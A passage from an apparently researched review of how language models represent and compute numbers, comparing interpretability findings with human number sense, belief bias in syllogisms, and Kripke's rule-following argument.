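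The experiments examined layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer, and used only problems that the model solved. Distributed alignment search found a 22-dimensional causal subspace for each of the four conditions. Swapping coordinates in that subspace between two problems made the model write the other problem's full answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

Then they used the subspace from one condition to intervene in another. They measured recovery as the intervention's success rate divided by that of the second condition's own subspace, after subtracting a random subspace's success rate from both. Within text or within images, recovery averaged 77.3% when subspaces were transferred between addition and subtraction. Recovery was lower between text and images. The table gives the recovery for each direction of transfer.

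| Transfer | Direct reuse | With rotation | With rotation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, text to image | 30.3 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| Subtraction, text to image | 53.4 | 81.1 | 98.3 |
| Addition, image to text | 59.9 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Subtraction, image to text | 69.2 | 82.8 | 93.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 71.8 | 91.4 |

Direct reuse applies directions learned on text to images. For the rotated transfers in the other two columns, Juan and colleagues intervene along directions learned on images. They take from text only the change that turns one answer into another, such as 31 into 52, and convert it with a rotation fitted on other problems. The 91.4% therefore means that changes between numbers have nearly the same geometry in both formats, but not that the directions are the same.

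Random rotations recovered almost nothing. Allowing any linear transformation instead of a rotation and a single scale raised the average only to 96.3%. The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and about 1.28 from images to text, so changing the answer moves the internal state less when the problem comes from an image.

The rotations can also be chained. To get from addition in text to subtraction in images, one can convert to images and then to subtraction, or the reverse. Both routes recovered 79.9% on average, almost the same as the 80.7% from rotations fitted directly.

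An image of printed digits is a fairly easy test of whether a model has one representation of quantity, because the model may read "17 + 35" off the image and then proceed much as it does with text. A picture of 17 dots next to 35 dots would be a harder test.

### A digit held back for the next step

The four conditions might also look alike merely because the model is about to write the same digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so before it answers 52, it has to favour the token "5". To separate this preparation from the rest of the representation, Juan and colleagues divided each 22-dimensional subspace into nine "readout" directions, which affect the digits' scores, and 13 hidden directions, which have no direct effect on them. Nine readout directions are enough to tell ten digit tokens apart because only the differences between the tokens' output vectors matter.

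When Juan and colleagues removed the part of the subspace that affects digit scores, interventions changed the complete answer less than 1% of the time. Intervening on the hidden directions alone changed it only 3% to 6% of the time, but these directions still contained information about the number. After aligning two conditions on 80 of the 100 possible answers, the researchers could match representations of the other 20 across conditions 75.5% of the time. The rate was 38.3% for random sets of 13 directions with no effect on the digit scores, and chance is 5%.

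The hidden directions affect what the model writes next. Juan and colleagues built a state whose readout part came from a problem with the answer 52 and whose hidden part came from one with the answer 57. The model began with 5 and then usually wrote 7. Across many such pairs, it gave the answer from the hidden part 69.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the hidden part came from an unrelated number. In a separate test, they supplied the shared first digit, and the model's preferred second digit matched the hidden part in 77.6% of cases. The effect appeared at the next token, two layers after the intervention, where attention reads back the altered state.

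Juan and colleagues say the hidden directions hold an abstract number that the model works out in advance and then spells out. The interventions would fit just as well if the directions held only the next digit. When the readout part came from 52 and the hidden part from 67, the model wrote 57 about half the time, taking the tens digit from the readout part and only the units digit from the hidden part. The matching test, however, suggests that the hidden directions hold more than the last digit. There are only ten possible last digits, so someone who knew only that digit could identify at most half of 20 numbers. The hidden directions therefore seem to contain some information about the tens as well, though the swaps don't show that the model uses it.

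The same geometry appeared when the model only had to repeat a number, so it isn't specific to arithmetic. Juan and colleagues also found the hidden geometry and its delayed effect in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

### Periodic directions in Llama and Gemma

Gemma's numbers also form visible circles at late layers, but these matter much less for its answers than the circles in Llama 3.1 8B. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's causal subspace by how closely they matched the periodic features, then intervened on the top 11. This recovered about 84% of the subspace's full effect in Llama but only about 23% in Gemma. Intervening on Gemma's other 11 directions recovered about 7%, so the full effect required intervening on both halves together.

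The comparison favours Llama somewhat, because its subspace had only 16 dimensions and the top 11 covered more of it. A more direct test gave the same ordering, as pushing the state along the periodic directions made the intended number the model's top prediction 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% in Gemma.

Tokenization may explain part of this difference. Llama outputs 52 as a single token, so it has to determine the whole number in one step, and the circle for the last digit can directly help pick out the answer. Gemma has to output the 5 first, and the last digit doesn't help with that. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark used to explain addition in three models also explains it in a fourth, even when the fourth model's numbers visibly lie on circles.

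### What the models converge on

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They suggested that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. Findings about numbers seem to support the hypothesis. Systems as different as GloVe and DeepSeek-V3 represent numbers with the same waves, eight language models space numbers similarly, and Gemma's representations of sums in text and in images match after a rotation.

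But the periods of those waves depend on notation, not on the numbers themselves. A network that adds in base 15 learns different remainders from one that adds in base 10. The models in these studies learned from people who write in base 10, so their agreement may reflect a shared convention more than the nature of numbers. DeepSeek-V3 offers some evidence against this, because remainders for division by 7 can be read from it even though decimal notation doesn't make them easy to see. This may mean that the largest models go beyond the notation, but a single model is weak evidence.

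Usama and Chang argue in *Convergence without understanding* (2026) that language models can have similar representations and still reason differently. The small networks in earlier sections support this, since clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. Fu and colleagues' LSTM is a more extreme case, because it has the right waves but a linear probe can't read remainders from them. Similarity measures can't detect such differences because they compare networks' internal states but not how the networks use them. Even if two models share a geometry for numbers, a researcher who has verified how one model adds still has to test the other.

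## Comparisons with human number sense and human reasoning

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human habits with numbers and arguments along with decimal notation. Psychologists have measured those habits for decades, so researchers can compare the models with people. A close match is hard to interpret, though, because a network can resemble people without working the way they do.

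### How people handle numbers

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, divide human numerical ability into two systems. The approximate number system estimates quantities without counting, while the symbolic system calculates exactly, using numerals and rules that people learn from their culture. Estimation needs no schooling; according to *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, newborn babies, chickens and fish can all do it.

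Human estimates follow Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the quantities. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 12 needs about 120 dots to notice a difference from 100. People show related effects when they pick the larger of two written numbers. They are faster with 1 and 9 than with 1 and 2 (the distance effect), and faster with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9 (the size effect).

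A mental number line with logarithmic spacing would explain both effects. In base-2 logarithms, 1 and 9 are 3.17 apart, 1 and 2 are 1 apart, and 8 and 9 are 0.17 apart. But an evenly spaced line would predict much the same response times if people's sense of a number became blurrier in proportion to its size, so response times alone can't show how the line is spaced. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that formal training makes people's number line more evenly spaced, although logarithmic spacing persists in estimation and with large numbers.

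Exact arithmetic with place value is a learned practice. Adults recall most sums of one-digit numbers and use various strategies for larger ones. For 36 + 59, one person adds 60 and takes away 1, another adds the tens and then the units, and a third pictures the written columns and carries. Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for this sum. One makes a rough estimate of the answer's size, and the other works like a remembered entry in the addition table. Each path has a human counterpart, though the method as a whole isn't quite any of the three strategies above.

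### Three sources of likeness

Some similarities between neural networks and humans may come from shared constraints. Any brain or program that judges quantities over a wide range with limited precision can tolerate an error of 5 in 500 but not in 10. Other similarities may come from notation. A code with a period of 10 reflects how people write numbers, and there is no reason to expect it in a newborn or a fish. The remaining source is imitation, where a model reproduces answers that people have given, including their mistakes.

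If a model finds large numbers hard to distinguish because its precision is limited, it should have the same difficulty on unfamiliar problems. If it has only copied people's answers, we can't predict how it will behave on problems that nobody has written about.

### Number-selective units in vision networks

Networks trained on photographs can help isolate shared pressures, because their training includes no human judgments of quantity. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to name the main object in a photograph, using a design inspired by the visual system. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 items and recorded the responses of 37,632 units in its last feature layer. Images with more items usually also have more dark area, so one set of images kept the total area and density constant. Another set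 used varied shapes and kept the group's overall outline the same.

Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if its response depended on the number of items (p < 0.01) but not on which set the image came from. They found 3,601 such units, or 9.6% of the total. Each responded most strongly to one number and more weakly to numbers further away, much like neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. The response curves were lopsided on a linear scale and nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic one. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted about as well, so the result supports a compressed scale but not specifically a logarithmic one.

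A second, much smaller network learned to judge from these units whether two images contained the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time on new images, where guessing would give 50%. Like people, it made more mistakes when the numbers were closer together (the distance effect) and when numbers the same distance apart were larger (the size effect). But the second network is in effect a probe, so its success doesn't show that the vision network uses number to recognise objects.

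Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Nasr and colleagues' finding is a statistical mistake. They say the study used too few images for so many units, and that the same analysis would find "number-sensing" units in a network with random weights. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the test's assumptions hold, about 376 units should pass by chance at p < 0.01, roughly a tenth of the number that did.

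Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a vision network, and still found units tuned to number. KAIST, their university in Korea, presents a later paper from the group as evidence that innate cognitive functions can arise without learning. Zhang and Wu think that finding such units in a random network discredits the test, whereas the KAIST group sees the units as a possible origin of the number sense. Retesting the units with new images can help decide between these readings, because a unit that passed by luck should lose its preferred number.

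Training seems to make the units more like real neurons. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* compared an object-recognition network before and after training. The untrained network had many number-selective units, but their responses varied more than those in the trained network, and their preferred numbers clustered at the extremes of the range. About a third of these untrained units preferred an empty image. Neurons in animals represent the middle of the range more evenly.

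None of this likeness to human number sense can come from decimal notation or from copying people's judgments of number, and it is the best evidence for shared pressures. "Pressure" is too strong a word for untrained networks, though, because nothing has yet pushed them towards judging quantity. Their tuning to number would be a by-product of their structure.

### The spacing of numbers in language models

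Cacioli's probes showed that language models also tend to represent magnitude on a compressed scale. Hu and colleagues looked for the human effects in four models, including BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, using the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples." They used the similarity of two numbers' internal states as a stand-in for response time, since models don't take longer to compare close numbers in a single step. They assumed that the comparison should be slower when the states are more similar.

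BERT and Qwen2.5-Math both fitted the distance effect almost perfectly. The size effect was stable in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared in sentences about a number being greater than another or coming after it, and not in sentences about a number being smaller or coming before. Hu and colleagues left out sentences about odd, even and prime numbers because the internal states for these sentences had a different structure.

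Some researchers conclude that language models represent relations between numbers in a human-like way. Their evidence supports a similar spacing of numbers, but the models don't compare numbers in their test, so it can't show that some comparisons are harder for a model than others. Neighbouring numbers also occur in similar sentences, so a model could represent them similarly without any pressure to judge magnitude. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closer to the human experiments by asking a model to compare items and measuring its confidence. Confidence generally rose with the distance between items in comparisons of size, but not in comparisons of order.

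### Numbers as strings of digits

Written numbers can also be close because they share digits, regardless of their magnitude. 100 and 200 differ in one digit, while 199 and 200 differ in all three. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how language models judge numbers. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of these numbers is a single token in the models.

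Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with two distances. String distance is the smallest number of digits that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Numerical distance, apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero, is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for 100 and 200 but only 0.005 for 199 and 200. A regression then measured how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, alone and together. In two further versions of the prompt, the researchers marked the numbers as integers or as strings, using the notation of programming languages. The table gives averages over the six models, in percent.

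| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical only | String only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 73 | 61 | 21 |
| Marked as integers | 72 | 65 | 16 |
| Marked as strings | 62 | 41 | 31 |

The two distances overlap, because numbers of similar size often share their first digit. String distance still adds 12 percentage points to the variation that numerical distance explains in the unlabelled prompt, and 7 or 8 points even when the prompt labels the numbers as integers. It had more influence when the researchers wrote the numbers in an unfamiliar base. For Llama 3.1 70B, string distance alone explained 11% of the variation in base 10 and 37% in base 4. A plausible reason is that the model has trouble working out the value of a number in base 4 and relies on its digits instead.

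Two numbers can reasonably be called "similar" because they share digits, so Marjieh and colleagues also set a problem with a right answer. For example, they asked which of two test tubes, with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound, was closer to the required 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube, the one sharing more digits with the target, in 37% of cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41% of cases.

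The similarity ratings don't predict these mistakes. String distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, about three times as much as in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the wrong three-digit tube 11% of the time and GPT-4o almost never did. A model can evidently mix digits with magnitude in one task but not in another, so its similarity ratings are a poor guide to its arithmetic.

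Marjieh and colleagues conclude that people and language models conceive of numbers in meaningfully different ways, but they didn't test any people. Their numerical distance is a formula based on theories of human number sense, and people who rated the same pairs of numbers might also give some weight to shared digits. Shops that charge £4.99 instead of £5 similarly expect digits to influence how people judge a price.

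### Carries and the cost of thinking

For models that reason in writing, the number of tokens they produce before answering is another stand-in for response time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the debate about this measure. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted people's response times on seven kinds of task, with an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 between them. Critics replied that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, and that models write at length even about 2 + 2.

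Hu and Wang examined arithmetic more closely, comparing people with two GPT-OSS models. People took longer on sums with a carry when the problems were written in digits, but not reliably when they were written in words. The larger model, with 120 billion weights, also wrote reliably more tokens for sums with a carry in digits, while the smaller model showed this pattern only weakly. Across four sources of difficulty, the models wrote more tokens for the harder version of a problem in 47 of 48 comparisons.

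The 48 comparisons are weaker evidence than 48 independent ones would be, because they are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings of reasoning effort, and the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. Problems with more numbers or more digits also take more tokens just to copy out. The carry effect is more informative, because a problem with a carry, such as 36 + 59, is no longer than one without, such as 31 + 52.

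Carrying adds a step to column addition, so a person and a model that both write out the columns should both take longer when a sum needs a carry. GPT-J answers in one step, and its errors showed no sign of carrying. The similarity between the person and the model may therefore come more from the written method than from the network.

People and reasoning models both take longer on harder problems, but they differ when correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem are compared. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, while models wrote more on theirs. The difference does not show up in averages across problems.

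### Belief bias

The best-known human error in logic is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are inclined to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid, and to reject "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid. Evans, Barston and Pollard described the effect in 1983.

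Language models make similar mistakes. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that content affected models' answers on both syllogisms and the Wason selection task, in which one chooses the cards that could show a rule to be false. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models choosing among several conclusions favoured plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a direct comparison of people and models by Eisape and colleagues (2024) as evidence of human-like biases.

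Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 more recent models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points, and 12 of the 14 models had a positive bias. Four of the most accurate models had a bias below 2 points.

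This measure has a flaw that affects the weaker models. Half of the syllogisms use invented words, such as "All blargs are zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments have conclusions classed as believable, while 58 valid and 64 invalid arguments have conclusions classed as unbelievable. A model that rejected every argument would be right in 64 of the 82 cases where logic and "belief" agree and in 20 of the 78 where they conflict. It would therefore get a bias score of 52 points even though belief played no part in its answers.

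The published accuracy figures allow an estimate of how much of each score comes from a general tendency to accept or reject arguments. The last column below gives the score a model would get if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates but ignored their content.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Reported bias | Expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
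| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | +0.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the highest reported bias, but nearly all of it comes from rejecting most arguments. Gemma appears to have the opposite of belief bias because it accepts most arguments, but after allowing for that, it shows a bias of about 11 points in the same direction as people. Over all 14 models, the tendency to accept or reject accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points of reported bias. Allowing for it leaves a smaller belief bias and changes the ranking of models. The title of a 2010 paper that Poddar and colleagues cite calls belief bias a response bias, which suggests that psychologists have had a similar argument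 about people.

The best models' answers matched the believability of the conclusions only about half the time. Poddar and colleagues also take this as evidence that these models struggle to judge plausibility, but the prompt asked whether the conclusion followed, so a model that ignored believability was following the instructions.

### Shared mistakes

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on different problems, so researchers also compare people and models item by item. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) did this for 160 problems that required choosing the better explanation. People got 84.6% right on problems where at least three quarters of the models chose correctly, and 48.7% where at least three quarters failed. After controlling for problem length, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67.

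The paper argues that the models can't have memorised these problems, because they would then have got nearly all of them right. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can also learn human habits of explanation from other text without having seen the test, and those habits would lead it to the same wrong answers.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday problem can raise or lower accuracy in both people and models, even when the problem seems to require the same knowledge. Different models also made very similar errors. The researchers had to check whether some of their online participants were language models, since this would make the human results look more like the models' results.

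### Which designs can separate the sources

Pressures shared by humans and networks are easiest to test in systems that have had no access to human answers or numerals. The vision networks meet this condition, and so do Grant and colleagues' counting networks. The counting networks are less exact at large counts, which a shared pressure could explain, but so could a lack of practice.

To test whether a representation comes from notation, researchers have to change the notation during training. The remainders that Fu and colleagues' networks learned changed with the number base, so they come from the notation. Marjieh and colleagues changed the base only in the prompt, which can't remove what a model has already learned from decimal text. Human habits also affect how often round numbers appear in that text, and researchers can remove this influence only by altering the text.

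Imitation is harder to rule out in a language model, because nobody can list all the human reasoning in its training data. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to reproduce the written reasoning of teacher models, which had been trained by reinforcement on right answers. The smaller models still wrote at length, but the correlation between their token counts and people's response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. Copying the form of the reasoning was not enough to reproduce the human pattern of effort. This makes shared pressures a more likely explanation for the teachers' similarity to people, though the teachers had also started from human text.

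In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) trained a network with 635 weights to predict how often people give each of nine possible responses to the 64 classic syllogisms, so its resemblance to human reasoners clearly comes from training on their responses. On syllogisms left out of training, the predictions of the network's more elaborate part had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers. A published program based on the psychological theory that people imagine possible situations and look for counterexamples reaches about 0.80 on the full set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a network can match human answers well without searching for counterexamples.

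Matching people perfectly would also be the wrong goal for anyone who wants valid reasoning. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) notes that people's answers to syllogisms differ substantially from what logic requires, and that earlier studies found a shift towards logic when people retook the test a week later. The more closely Anthony's network imitates people, the more of their mistakes it reproduces and the further it falls from the standard of result. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* relies on a method that few people use but logicians would recognise as valid. A language model translates each syllogism into formal logic, and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. Belief can therefore affect the translation but not the verdict on the translated argument.

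## Philosophical arguments: following a rule and having a concept

Judging whether a model adds by a valid method requires identifying the rule it follows. It is hard to identify even the rule a person follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His main example is addition, so the argument applies almost unchanged to neural networks.

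### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have said 5, because by "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic rejects every candidate that Kripke considers.

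The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. First, it is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by any sign, and the sceptic does not dispute this. Second, it is the right reply to "68 + 57" provided that "+" stands for addition. The sceptic denies that anything about the speaker's past use of "+" makes it stand for addition.

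She might answer that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has used the word "count" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can reinterpret that word too. If she explains "count" with another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person answering the sceptic must cite a fact that both picks out the right answer to every possible sum and shows why she is justified in giving that answer.

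Training puts a network in a similar position. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Each of the remaining pairs, about 8,900 of them, had 113 possible answers, so the number of functions that fitted the training data perfectly was 113 to the power of about 8,900. The network learned addition because its design and training, including weight decay, favoured some functions over others. This explains why the network adds, but the sceptic would still ask why addition was the right way to continue from the examples.

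### Whether a mechanism settles the rule

The most natural reply is that a person means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer any such question with the sum. Interpretability seems to strengthen this reply, because knowing a network's mechanism helps us predict its answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) develops a related idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, so it can conform to several rules at once. For example, a network that recognises cats may conform equally well to a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, the system must also contain a causal structure that explains why its outputs fit that rule.

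Finding a network's mechanism eliminates many rival rules. A lookup table and a carrying circuit can agree on every two-digit sum, but researchers can distinguish them by intervening on the network. For addition modulo 113, researchers can also test all 12,769 pairs, so there are no untested inputs on which rival rules could differ.

Nothing in the network fixes what its tokens stand for. Suppose the token that people read as 5 really stood for 10, the token for 4 stood for 8, and so on, with every number doubled modulo 113. Then 5 + 4 = 9 would become 10 + 8 = 18, and every other entry in the table would also remain true. The clock algorithm would still work, because a wave of frequency 14 in the original numbers is a wave of frequency 7 in the doubled ones. The token read as 5 stands for 5 because the people who prepared the data used it that way.

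The range is a serious problem for ordinary addition. Kripke points out that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it starts to differ from addition just beyond her limit. A network's limit can come early enough to measure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned language models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on slightly longer ones. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got exactly right.

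| Model and added help | Longest operand in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, number features | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, number features | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, column positions | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
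| Lucie 7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie 7B, number features | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

"Number features" means that the model also received waves and a rough magnitude computed from each number, with extra training to use them. "Column positions" means that it also received the column of each digit.

Without help, Qwen3 behaves rather like someone who means a quus that departs from plus after 20 digits. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned the rule should get worse gradually as numbers grow, which seems right. If it made errors at a constant rate per digit, one or two more digits would lower its accuracy by a few percentage points, not by all 76.

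But the model's errors may come more from reading the numbers than from adding them. The column positions raised accuracy on the longest sums from 0 to 34.2%, although they contain no information about carrying. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the two abilities. They also report that the number features made the last digit of the sum much easier to decode from Llama's internal state (a probe's accuracy rose from 12.7% to 84.8%), although the model still failed on longer numbers. But the probe used operands below 1,000, so it can't show that the last digit was available in the 16-digit sums that the model got wrong.

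In another experiment, they gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3 32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. A constant error rate per digit would predict 48% at the longer length, so the decline is close to what we would expect from someone who follows the rule carelessly. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 0%, where a constant error rate would predict about 25%. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correctly written steps, which is more damaging to the idea that it follows the rule. Having the rule in the prompt evidently doesn't ensure that the model applies it, which is a practical version of the problem with "count". These open models are some way behind the best current ones, so the percentages will become outdated sooner than the test design.

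Error is also hard to explain in terms of dispositions. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. If its dispositions determined what it meant by "+", all of its answers would be correct, because they would match whatever odd function it computes. One could count only its answers under ideal conditions, but to choose those conditions one must already know that it is supposed to add.

Knowing the mechanism sometimes helps to identify a mistake. When Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues could often show that it had computed the right total but failed to convert it to a month. But GPT-J's answers that are off by 10 seem to come from the normal working of its last stage, which gives high scores to numbers 10 apart. To see that these answers are mistakes, one has to compare them with the correct sums.

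### What a system will do and what it ought to do

Even if a person's dispositions covered every addition problem, Kripke would object that they describe only what she will answer. Someone who means plus *ought* to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even on a day when she is tired and says 115. A circuit diagram gives more detail, but it too describes only what a network will answer, not what it ought to answer.

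Philosophers disagree about how strong this "ought" is. Some hold that meaning something by a word creates an obligation to use it correctly, and others deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes intermediate positions, on which meaning has only conditional implications. On these views, a person who means plus should say 125 if they want to give the true answer.

A conditional "ought" is enough for checking a model's sums. Users want the sum, so they can call 85 a wrong answer to 36 + 59 without deciding whether the model means anything by "+", just as they can with a pocket calculator.

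Some philosophers think a system's history can supply a standard of correctness. On this view, a heart that doesn't pump is defective because evolution selected hearts for pumping. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report Mollo and Millière's argument that training is also a form of selection, so an internal state can acquire the function of representing something. The state is then in error when it becomes active for something else.

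This explains errors within the trained range better than it explains what should happen beyond it. Training on operands of up to 20 digits selected Qwen3 for adding numbers of that length, which is equally compatible with plus and with a quus that differs from plus once operands reach 21 digits. Language models also learn first by predicting text, including text with wrong sums. Judged by prediction, a model succeeds when it repeats a common human mistake where the text contains it.

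### Teaching, correction and reasons

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke stops looking for a fact inside the individual that determines what she means. People are entitled to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct her when her answers differ. On this view, correctness depends on a shared practice of teaching, checking and giving reasons.

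*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If agreement alone were enough, an accurate model would count as adding, and so would a calculator. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, with a model on a benchmark, which is tested against a fixed list of old judgments.

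The contrast is less sharp outside the benchmark. *Technohybridism* (2026) concedes that a distribution of word use is not a norm, but points out that people interpret, correct and accept what models write. Developers also train models on human ratings and checked answers. Models are therefore corrected, but it is less clear that they can keep to a rule when a correction is wrong. Experiments can test this. A model that follows the rule for addition should withdraw 85 when a user points out the missed carry in 36 + 59, and should keep 95 when a user insists on 85. A model that changes its answer in both cases is deferring to the user.

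The communal account also has a problem with range, because even a whole community has done only finitely many sums. Its members have a procedure for longer ones, but the sceptic can reinterpret that procedure just as he reinterpreted "count". This point is conceded in Kripke's solution, which is meant to show only that people are entitled to talk about meaning as they do. When models are assessed under this account, the community sets the standard. As Barman and colleagues note, this leaves open what ability inside a system produces the correct answers, which has to be investigated by experiment.

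### Concepts as roles in reasoning

Inferentialism, which Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed, similarly holds that a concept's content lies in its role in inference. On this view, a parrot that reliably says "red" when it sees something red still lacks the concept, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". For Brandom, making a claim also means committing oneself to its consequences and owing reasons to anyone who challenges it.

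By this standard, someone who claims that 36 + 59 = 95 should also accept that 95 − 59 = 36, deny that the sum is even, and withdraw the claim if its consequences turn out to be false. Reading 95 from a model's state with a probe doesn't test any of this. A better test would change the internal sum from 95 to 85 and check whether the model's answers to several follow-up questions change with it. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between sums and months are a small example, since the same internal total led to the appropriate answer in each. Such experiments can show that a state has the right causal role, but to find out whether a model stands by its commitments, people have to challenge it and see how it behaves.

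Inferentialism sets no threshold for how many of these inferences a system may get wrong and still have the concept. People who show belief bias still understand the word "all". It is harder to credit GPT-2 Medium with that understanding, because on one valid form of syllogism it nearly always preferred a conclusion that contradicted a premise.

A related requirement comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, which builds both sentences from the same parts, but they argued that neural networks offer no such explanation. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later proposed a training method, meta-learning for compositionality, which they argue lets a network match this human ability. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and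 Mascarenhas (2026) found that the resulting model did poorly on rules even slightly unlike those in its training. This is good evidence against that solution, but other networks need to be tested separately.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They look for internal structures that make such connections, and they distinguish three grades of understanding.

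Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

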